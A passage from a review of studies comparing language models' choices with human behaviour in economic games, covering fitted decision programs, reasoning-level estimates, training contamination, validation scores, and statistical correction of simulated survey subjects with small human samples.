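The comparison with the neural network is more informative than the one with the learning model. There are 81 possible histories of two rounds, so each occurs fewer than four times on average in a 300-round game. This gives the learning model little chance to learn, and a simpler one might have done better. The neural network does not have this problem, so the human program probably misses few patterns that a flexible predictor could find in this amount of data.

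### How the programs for people and models differ

Many programs fitted about equally well, so for each set of players, Wang and colleagues studied the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best. All five of these programs keep a table of how well each move has done. They also count the opponent's past moves and use the count to guess the next move and counter it.

| Feature of the program | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
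|---|---|---|---|---|
| A move's value depends on | both players' last moves | both players' last moves | both players' last moves | nothing else |
| Counts of the opponent's moves | overall | after each of its possible last moves | after each possible pair of its last two moves | overall |
| Updates the values of moves not played | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tends to repeat the last move | yes | yes | no | yes |

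Wang and colleagues attribute the higher win rates of the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 to their more detailed counts of the opponent's moves. A bot that rotates through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so overall counts don't help predict its next move. Counting which move follows rock does help, because the bot usually plays paper next.

The programs also suggest that slow learning could explain why people did little better than chance against the two medium-difficulty bots, whose next move depends only on their last move and whether it won. The value table in the human program has 27 entries, one for each move after each pair of last moves, which in principle is enough information to beat these bots. But the human program updates only the value of the move played, so each entry gets about 11 updates in 300 rounds. The programs for Gemini and GPT 5.1 update the values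 of all three moves every round, so each entry gets about 33.

The models also received a complete record of the earlier rounds in every prompt, whereas people saw the result of each round and had to remember it. Some of the difference in detail may therefore come from the record rather than from how the players reason. Giving people a written list of past moves would test this.

Wang and colleagues also tested each program on the other players' games, refitting its settings each time so that only its structure carried over. Among the Gemini models and GPT 5.1, each model's program predicted the other models' moves almost as well as their own programs did. The human program predicted the language models' moves significantly worse than their own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves significantly worse than the human program did.

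### What a well-fitting program says about causes

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how players decide. A good fit shows that the information a program uses is enough to predict players' moves fairly well, and it counts against processes that ignore this information, such as choosing at random. But it doesn't show that people keep a table of 27 values in their heads.

One player might remember what the opponent did after each pair of moves, and another might remember the payoff each move would have earned. Because the opponent's move determines those payoffs, both players hold nearly the same information and could choose alike in every round. If they did, no amount of data from this game could distinguish them.

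The human program also uses one group of settings for all 411 people. If half of them always repeated a winning move and half always switched, a program that treated everyone alike could initially forecast a 50% chance that each person would repeat, even though nobody plays that way.

The search may have favoured some explanations over others. Nearly all the well-fitting programs include value tables, and most include opponent counts, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that these parts matter. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every program and drew on theories in its training text, so these parts could be common partly because Gemini tends to write them. All the researchers worked at Google, which makes Gemini.

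Changing the game can distinguish between explanations that fit the original data equally well. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in rock-paper-scissors. On one measure the models resembled people. The next move depended on the last result for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. The researchers then introduced two bots. One repeated its move after a win and switched after a loss to whatever beat its last move. People won 2.0 more rounds than this bot on average, and the models won 4.5 more. The other repeated its move after a loss and switched after a win to the move its last one would have beaten. People won 6.4 more rounds than this bot on average, and the models won 6.4 fewer.

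DeepSeek-R1 did worst against that bot, winning 20 fewer rounds, and only Claude 3.7 came out slightly ahead. The stronger models in Wang and colleagues' study beat bots with similar rules, so later models may not share this weakness. Still, the two groups had depended on the last result in similar ways, and this hid a large difference in how they adapted to a new opponent.

### A guessing game and its disguised version

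Another way to compare reasoning is to estimate how many steps ahead each player thinks. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closer to two-thirds of the average of the two numbers wins. In the human data, 168 students guessed 35 on average, and 130 experts from economics and psychology conferences guessed 22 on average.

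The researchers built 24 agents from two Claude models, the small Haiku 3.5 and the larger Sonnet 3.7. Some agents answered directly, and others first wrote down what they expected the opponent to guess. Some had no persona, some had a short role such as "novice", and some had a full biography. Half also answered three questions, including what a person like them should do in this situation. The researchers added a learning model from economics as the 25th agent.

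Trencsenyi and colleagues converted guesses into levels of reasoning by assuming that level-0 players guess 50 on average and that each further level multiplies this by two-thirds, giving 33, 22 and 15. The most elaborate Haiku agent came within 0.02 levels of the human average, while the Sonnet agents missed it by between 0.95 and 2.8 levels.

Although the levels match, the guesses match poorly. By the earth mover's distance, that Haiku agent's guesses were 16 points away from people's, and the best of the 25 agents was 14 away. Guesses spread evenly over every number would be at least 21 away, because the distance can't be smaller than the gap between the two averages. 23% of people guessed 0, which the Haiku agents almost never did.

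The conversion also gives little evidence of how anyone reasoned. If the guesses are $a$ and $b$ with $a < b$, the target is $(a+b)/3$. The lower guess misses it by $|2a-b|/3$ and the higher guess by $(2b-a)/3$, which is always larger. So the lower guess always wins, and 0 is the safest choice. Guesses of 33 and 10 both win against an opponent who guesses 50. Someone who chooses 33 has probably overlooked how much their own guess moves the average, and a count of reasoning steps doesn't capture that mistake.

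The disguised version of the game moved the range to 100–200, so that answers memorised from the usual version would no longer work. Haiku agents gave more guesses inside the new range than Sonnet agents did. The researchers subtracted 100 from the new guesses and compared them with the old ones. For the plainest agents, the distribution of guesses moved by 2.7 points with Haiku and 16 with Sonnet. The researchers concluded that Sonnet, the larger model, is probably more prone to overfitting.

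The guesses outside the range support that conclusion, because a player who understood the rules would not make them. The comparison after subtracting 100 is much weaker evidence. In the new range a random guess averages 150, and two-thirds of that is 100, the lowest number allowed. One step of reasoning gives the equilibrium, whereas in the original game it gave 33. A player who reasoned about the new rules should guess quite differently, yet a model that just added 100 to its old answers would get a perfect score. Trencsenyi and colleagues collected no human guesses for this version and assumed that people would play it as they played the original.

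### Retrieved answers and fixed levels

Two papers from 2026 propose that language models retrieve a familiar answer while people work one out. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested the idea in two group games, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, four players decide in each of ten rounds how many of their 20 tokens to put in a shared pot.

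When Teo told the largest model the other players' average contribution, it gave more as that average rose, about as steeply as people do. But over the ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.9 tokens per round, while those of models of every size rose slightly. The largest model also gave more when the game had no fixed end, as people do in similar experiments, but it didn't cut its contribution in the last round when the end was known. Teo concludes that a model's level of reasoning depends on the type of game and stays the same throughout.

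This evidence is behavioural, and Teo acknowledges that it doesn't establish what the models compute internally. It also covers only one family of fairly small models, and Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round.

The companion paper, Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), has no new data and states the idea as two equations:

$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta, \qquad y_{\text{LLM}} = y_{\text{strategic}}$$

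$y_{\text{strategic}}$ is the choice that standard theory prescribes, and $\delta$ is the gap that arises because people can't do the full calculation. In well-known games, a language model can retrieve the solution from its training text, so the theory predicts that its $\delta$ is about zero. A model told to imitate human mistakes would only retrieve examples of them.

Teo proposes four tests for a human kind of $\delta$: it should vary with features of the game, lean in a predictable direction, depend on the player's own earlier choices, and stay stable when the wording changes. The last test fits earlier results. For example, GPT-4 stopped cooperating altogether when Polachek and colleagues relabelled its options. But other evidence contradicts the equation for language models. Teo's own survey includes a finding that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma,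 compared with 37% for people, so the model was further from the equilibrium than people were. In rock-paper-scissors, the programs for three of the four language models include a tendency to repeat the last move, as the human program does.

The theory also allows $y_{\text{strategic}}$ to be a Nash equilibrium, a level-k prediction or a quantal response equilibrium, depending on the game. Unless researchers fix this choice beforehand, they can make almost any result fit. This is less of a problem for Teo's most specific prediction, which is that people should depart from theory by at least half a standard deviation more against an identifiable opponent than when they see only group totals.

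### Whether more capable models are less like people

If capable models retrieve or calculate the best answer while people don't, better models should resemble people less. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study asked people and models to judge the likely results of 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe, before any play. Among OpenAI's models, agreement with people rose from GPT-4 to o1 to o3. It then fell with GPT-5, although GPT-5's judgments were the closest to optimal play.

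The researchers could estimate the optimal result for 78 of the games. The R² with that result was 0.62 for people's average judgments, 0.50 for o1's judgments, 0.71 for o3's and 0.82 for GPT-5's. The models were therefore most like people when they judged the games about as well as people did, and less like them once they judged much better.

In rock-paper-scissors, a 2024 study that Wang and colleagues cite found that GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people, whereas GPT 5.1 now does better. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated reasoning levels for 22 models in 13 games. In a further comparison with human data, people ranked around the middle, and 17 model set-ups had higher levels than they did.

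However, these estimates of reasoning level are a poor guide to a model's general ability. Jia and colleagues estimated o1's level at 4.7 in a game of pure competition and 0.14 in a Prisoner's Dilemma-type game. Every player from level 1 up should defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the method can't distinguish a model that cooperates out of something like goodwill from one that chooses without thinking.

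The evidence on the other side comes mostly from outside two-person games. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 base models of different sizes and training compute. Error in predicting choices from Psych-101, the dataset Centaur was trained on, fell steadily as training compute grew. *SimBench* (2025) similarly reports that larger models generally match the distribution of human answers better.

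Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve predictions in at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments. These include a study of risky choices, which may be closer to one-shot games than the learning tasks that make up much of the collection. Even after fine-tuning, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones on four of the hard tasks.

Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate models' own choices and judgments from their predictions of what people will do. GPT 5.1 was trying to win, and Collins and colleagues asked models for their own judgments. As models become more capable, such answers get closer to the best one than people's answers do. Ziems and colleagues and *SimBench* instead scored predictions of what people would do, and a larger model may know more about people. Larger models in the Princeton thesis also generally gave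 better predictions for Zhu and colleagues' 2×2 games.

Telling a model that plays well to act like a person doesn't reliably make it a good predictor. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested twelve models as stand-ins for computer users. OpenAI's smaller models scored 60.3 on average and its larger ones 56.5, although all twelve models scored within a narrow range. Forecasts can also get worse as models get larger, as they did for the Qwen 2.5 Coder models that Shapira and colleagues tested on bargaining.

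Ziems and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion parameters. On many tasks, models of that size may still be below human level, where more ability should bring them closer to people, so results from them can't show what happens after a model passes that level. Collins and colleagues found that instructions could move o3's judgments towards optimal play, but that it was harder to make GPT-5 judge like a human novice. Researchers who use the strongest models as simulated subjects depend on instructions to do this.

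## When simulated subjects can stand in for people

A researcher who replaces people with simulated subjects may want to know what share of a population makes each choice, how those choices change when the game changes, or what one particular person will choose. A model can predict one of these well and the others poorly. In the invented example below, two models forecast cooperation rates in games A and B, and people cooperate less in game B.

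| | Game A | Game B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Model 1 | 55% | 55% | none |
| Model 2 | 80% | 70% | −10 points |

Model 1 predicts the population's choices more accurately, with an error of 5 points in each game, compared with 20 for model 2. But model 2 is better for estimating how the new rules change cooperation. Neither model predicts which people cooperate.

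Real models can also match people's choices at one stake but not how those choices change with the stakes. In Polachek and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5's cooperation rate was fairly close to the Japanese students' at 100 yen, but it rose with the stakes while theirs fell.

### Predicting a particular person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran one large test on individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They had 1,052 Americans talk to an AI interviewer about their lives for two hours, answer long surveys, and play economic games for money. The games were the dictator game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game (players pay into a shared pot), and both roles of the trust game (one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return). Two weeks later everyone repeated the surveys and games, which showed how well a person's earlier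 answers predict their later ones.

Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, these agents predicted the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own earlier answers did. On the games, the interviews gave no measurable advantage over a prompt that listed only age, gender, race and political views.

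In a November 2026 revision under a new title, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and added agents given a person's survey answers. The table shows the average error over the five games, with every choice scaled from 0 to 1.

| Forecast of each person's choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| The sample's average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Agent with demographics only | 0.27 |
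| Agent with a short self-description | 0.27 |
| Agent with the interview | 0.28 |
| Agent with survey answers | 0.29 |
| Agent with both | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks apart | 0.21 |

The two-hour interviews did not improve the game forecasts, even though they clearly improved the survey forecasts. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people profess without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money is involved.

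The Prisoner's Dilemma results show that a forecast can improve for a population while getting worse for its members. People cooperated 64% of the time, agents given only demographics 98%, and agents given interviews 75%. But the demographic agents mispredicted 37% of individuals, and the interview agents 40%. When 64% of people cooperate, predicting cooperation for everyone is wrong 36% of the time, while predicting it for a random 75% is wrong about 43% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.36 + 0.25 \times 0.64$). The interviews therefore seem to provide a little information about who defects, but not enough to offset the errors added by predicting that some people defect.

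Fine-tuning has a similar problem. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers, and it had the lowest error of any model, 0.24, by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The participants also took part in five published social science experiments, one of them about trust. Across the five, the effects among most types of agent correlated with the effects among people at 0.91 to 0.94. But the typical effect was 4.9 times too large for agents with interviews and surveys, and 8.2 times too large for agents with demographics only. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study using the agents with interviews and surveys could recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

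*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger comparison, in which Cui, Li and Zhou re-ran 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Because these rates are about equal, a significant effect in the simulations is very weak evidence that people would show it.

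Small errors can still spoil an estimated effect, because what matters is whether they differ between the two versions of the game:

$$\text{simulated effect} = \text{human effect} + (\text{error in B} - \text{error in A})$$

If a model overstates cooperation by 3 points in one version of a game and understates it by 3 in the other, it looks accurate in both, but its estimate of the difference between them is off by 6 points, which may be more than the difference itself. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Naoki Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the resulting regression estimate was off by about 30%.

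### Training contamination

Training contamination can distort all three kinds of forecast. If a model's training text contains the human results of a game, the model can repeat them and look like a good forecaster. A textbook solution in the training text may instead lead the model to play the equilibrium, which can make it seem worse at predicting people.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, treat the model as a black box and ask when its accuracy on the researcher's sample can be trusted to match its accuracy on the wider population of cases. The two match if the model never saw the sample, or if the overlap between the sample and the training text is unrelated to how the researcher chose the sample.

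Suppose a family has 1,000 games, researchers have published human results for 50 of them, and a model has memorised those results. Its squared error is 0.005 on the 50 games and 0.030 on the rest, so its average over the family is about 0.029. A researcher who tests the model on 20 of the games with published results will measure an error of 0.005 and underestimate the family average by a factor of about six. If the researcher instead draws 20 games at random from the whole family, one on average will have published results, and the expected error is the correct 0.029. Random sampling protected Manning and Horton's average over their 883,320 games from this bias in the same way.

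Ludwig and colleagues also checked how much a model remembers. They gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of each bill, it still completed 330. They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass in about 92% of cases, but always predicting failure would have done slightly better, since about 93% of the bills failed in the House and 94% in the Senate.

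Instructions to forget are therefore no remedy. Researchers have tried three better ones.

**Disguised wording.** A researcher can disguise a game by renaming the options or telling a different story around the same payoffs. A capable model may still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from the order of its payoffs, and Ludwig and colleagues doubt that masking works widely. GPT-4 stopped cooperating when Polachek and colleagues relabelled its options, but it's hard to tell whether such a change happens because the model no longer recalls what it memorised or because it is sensitive to wording. Larger changes can turn the game into a different one, as happened in the guessing game with numbers from 100 to 200, and then the old human data no longer apply.

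**New games.** Human data that did not exist when a model was trained can't be in its training text. Cera Palatsi and colleagues' 320 further games and Manning and Horton's preregistered games rely on this protection. It requires paying people to play, and it is temporary because published results can enter the next model's training text. A new game may also resemble an old one closely enough for a model to reuse the answer, in which case the test shows only that the model can handle near copies. With closed models, companies may train on the material that researchers send them, and Ludwig and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt shifted from month to month without any announced change.

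**Open models.** Once a company publishes a model's weights, that version can't change, so data collected later can't have been used to train it. If the training text is also public, researchers can search it for the game, although a search finds copies more easily than paraphrases. Hullman and colleagues note that the models that best imitate people have tended to be large proprietary ones, whose training data are secret. Researchers may therefore have to accept weaker predictions to use a model whose training data they can check.

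### How researchers validate simulations

Even a clean test on new games isn't enough to establish whether a researcher may use simulated answers in place of human ones. Hullman and colleagues divide the justifications for doing so into two kinds.

They call one *heuristic validation*. The researcher shows that the model resembles people in some setting, then uses it in a related setting without human data. The evidence of resemblance takes several forms:

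- effects with the same direction and significance as in the human data
- effect sizes that correlate with the human ones
- accurate predictions of individual choices, or answers that judges can't tell from human ones
- agreement with theoretical predictions
- answers or explanations that look plausible to experts
- internal activity that predicts brain scans, which Binz and colleagues reported for Centaur

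In games, a model's agreement with theory is an especially poor sign that it can stand in for people. Nash equilibrium predicted play in Zhu and colleagues' games worse than a coin flip, so a model that follows it closely is probably a bad stand-in. Studies also rarely compare models with people on new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, and only one of them did so.

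Hullman and colleagues call the other family *statistical calibration*. The researcher collects some human answers in the setting of interest and uses them to correct the simulated ones. They consider heuristic validation good enough for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, because simulated answers that resemble human ones in one setting may still be systematically wrong in another.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, try to make the heuristic kind more rigorous. They test a model on one known effect at a time instead of asking whether it is humanlike in general. They rebuilt 12 published experiments, including the two-thirds guessing game, the trust game and a comparison of ultimatum and dictator offers. They gave each set of agents two scores, based only on the 45 hypotheses that later human studies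 had supported.

The Probability Alignment Score is the chance that the human and simulated data lead to the same conclusion. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues calculate the probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent. They then multiply the matching probabilities and add the products. If the probabilities are 95%, 0% and 5% for the human data and 10%, 60% and 30% for the simulated data, the score is $0.95 \times 0.10 + 0 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.30$, or 0.11.

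The Effect Consistency Score measures whether the sizes match. It is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between human and simulated effects}}{\text{the difference expected if the two were unrelated}}$$

If people show effects of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, and the agents' effects are exactly twice as large, the correlation is 1 but this score is only 0.44. So the score would reveal the inflation in Park and colleagues' experiments, which the correlations do not show.

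Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four kinds of prompt. In half the cases where people had shown an effect in one direction, the agents showed no effect or the opposite effect. Among effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. The best effect-size score of any set-up was 0.292. Telling a model to act as a human participant didn't help on average, and adding a life story to the persona helped with some effects and hurt with others.

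All 12 experiments are well known, so the models were probably trained on descriptions of most of them, yet they still missed half the effects. The models were mostly small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones might do better. The scores for effect size are also harsher than they look, because Liu and colleagues compare agents with the original studies, whose effects are often larger than those in later research. For example, the original gap between ultimatum and dictator offers was 1.58 standard deviations, but two of the three later sources they list put it at about 0.4, so agents that matched those two would be scored as badly wrong.

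### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Statistical calibration does not require evidence that the model is good. Suppose a researcher wants to know $\theta$, the average choice in a population, where cooperating is coded as 1 and defecting as 0. Given a description of any person, a model can produce a forecast $f$ of their choice. The researcher collects forecasts for a large number $N$ of people who never play, and both forecasts and real choices $y$ for a small number $n$ who do.

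The average of the $N$ forecasts is precise but may be biased. The bias is the average gap between forecast and choice, and the $n$ paired cases provide an estimate of it. Adding the average human-minus-model gap to the model's average removes the bias:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i - f(x_i)\big]$$

On average, the first term equals the mean forecast and the second equals the mean choice minus the mean forecast, so their sum equals the mean choice, however bad the model's forecasts are. Statisticians have developed this idea as prediction-powered inference.

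For example, say that 100 people play a game and 45 cooperate. The model's average forecast is 58% for those 100 people and 60% for 10,000 other people from the same population. The model overstates cooperation by 13 points among the people who played, so the corrected estimate for the population is $60 + (45 - 58)$, or 47%. This is 2 points above the human sample's 45% because the forecasts suggest that these 100 people were slightly less cooperative than the population.

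The benefit is precision. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - f)}{n}$$

and with 10,000 forecasts the first part is negligible. When people split evenly, a yes/no choice has a variance of 0.25, so 100 people alone give a variance of 0.0025 and a standard error of 5 points. If subtracting the forecast cuts the variance of each choice to 0.20, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points. To get that precision without the model, the researcher would need $100 \times 0.25 / 0.20$, or 125 people.

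A gain of 25 people is small, and a better model might not raise it much, because a single yes/no choice is hard to predict even for someone who knows the player well. Suppose half the population cooperates with one probability and half with another, and the model assigns each person the correct probability. The table shows how many people would be equivalent to 100 people plus this ideal model.

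| Chance of cooperating in the two halves | Remaining variance | Worth in people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.24 | 104 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.09 | 278 |

The gain is large only if most people's choices are close to certain. Zhu and colleagues' games give a realistic upper limit. Knowing the true share of people choosing each option in every game would cut the variance of a single choice from 0.25 to about 0.167, so 100 choices would be as informative as about 150 without that knowledge.

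The model doesn't help in the table's top row, which is the usual case for a baseline agent in a single game. Everyone sees the same payoff matrix and the agent knows nothing about the players, so its forecast is the same for all of them. Subtracting the same number from every choice leaves the variance unchanged. The model can even make the estimate less precise if the researcher uses a simulated choice in place of a probability. When that choice is an unrelated coin flip, the variance doubles to 0.50, and 100 people plus the model give only as much precision as 50 people alone.

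Researchers avoid this loss by giving the model's part of the formula a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. With the best weight and many forecasts, $n$ people give as precise an estimate as $n/(1 - r^2)$ people would without forecasts, where $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and choices. At a correlation of 0.45, about the highest that any base model reached in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, 100 people are equivalent to roughly 125. Published gains are smaller. Hullman and colleagues report one study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which together were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. A study of two social surveys found gains of up to 14%.

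Gains can be greater when the answer is a fact about a text rather than a person's choice. Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on labeling congressional bills by topic, a task on which trained readers mostly agree. With human labels for 250 of 5,000 bills, the corrected estimates had a lower average error than estimates from the human labels alone, for every model and prompt they tested.

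The method also limits the analytic flexibility that Cummins measured, whether or not it improves precision. After the correction, every prompt and model estimates the same human quantity, so researchers have much less to gain from searching among them.

To estimate the effect of a change in the rules, the researcher applies the correction to each version of the game and subtracts one result from the other. The method corrects only averages, so it can't correct predictions about a particular person. It also needs paired players from the population of interest, or a way to reweight them. A sample from a recruitment website corrects the model towards the people on that website, and Manning and Horton's comparison with the Tel Aviv students showed how much two groups can differ.

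Hullman and colleagues also caution that a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's bias may already have enough to answer the question. Zhu and colleagues paid $2 for 20 choices in short online games, and at that rate 25 extra people would cost about $50 plus fees. The correction is more useful when each participant is expensive, as in the high-stakes experiment in Northeast India.

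### Simulation as a pilot

Many researchers who reject simulated subjects as evidence still want to use them to plan studies. Igor Grossmann and others proposed in 2023 that simulated studies could at least generate hypotheses, which researchers would then test on people. Hullman and colleagues call this *simulate-then-validate* and see value in it, because pilot studies with few participants are noisy and researchers can cheaply try hundreds of designs on a model.

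Screening with simulated subjects has a weakness, because most candidate effects are absent or small and models exaggerate them. Suppose a researcher screens 100 changes to a game, of which 10 really affect people. If the model detects effects at the highest rates in Cui, Li and Zhou's comparison, it flags about 8 of the 10 real effects and about 75 of the 90 others. About 10% of the flagged changes are then real, the same share as before screening. Ranking the changes by predicted effect size could work better, but the ranking would be rough. In an earlier study by Manning, Zhu and Horton, simulated experiments predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two misses were among the smaller ones.

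Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, argue that simulated pilots can be useful even if the simulated answers are inaccurate. Their tool runs a draft study on 50 simulated participants with varied backgrounds and examines the reasoning each one writes before answering. If the participants interpret a question in incompatible ways, the question is probably badly worded, whatever answers they choose. One draft survey asked how often people had come across AI-made content. The simulated reasoning showed that the question mixed up how much of it people had seen with how good they were at spotting it.

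Hazra and colleagues found that the tool produced more new and better criticisms than human pilots at a similar or lower cost, and 12 experienced researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful. For an experimental game, it could flag instructions that don't make clear whether players will meet the same opponent again. But instructions that confuse a model may not confuse people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had to rewrite the festival's instructions because the models misunderstood them, although hundreds of visitors had played the games with the originals.

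### The case against substitution

According to Hullman and colleagues, Austin Kozlowski and James Evans suggest that a model that has matched people in one context could then simulate people where human data are out of reach, such as in the past or future, or in experiments too risky to run. Simulations would be most valuable in these settings, but nobody could check them there or collect the paired cases needed to correct them.

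Hullman and colleagues oppose replacing people with simulated subjects in confirmatory research for that reason. To know that a model's errors don't distort an estimate, a researcher would already need to know how people behave, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Ludwig and colleagues likewise argue from econometrics that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it. Gao and colleagues reached a similar view from the 11–20 game.

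Park and colleagues have the strongest incentive to favour simulated subjects, since three of them co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They still write that their findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. They ask for validation against people wherever a study needs accurate effect sizes, differences between subgroups or the distribution of answers in a population.
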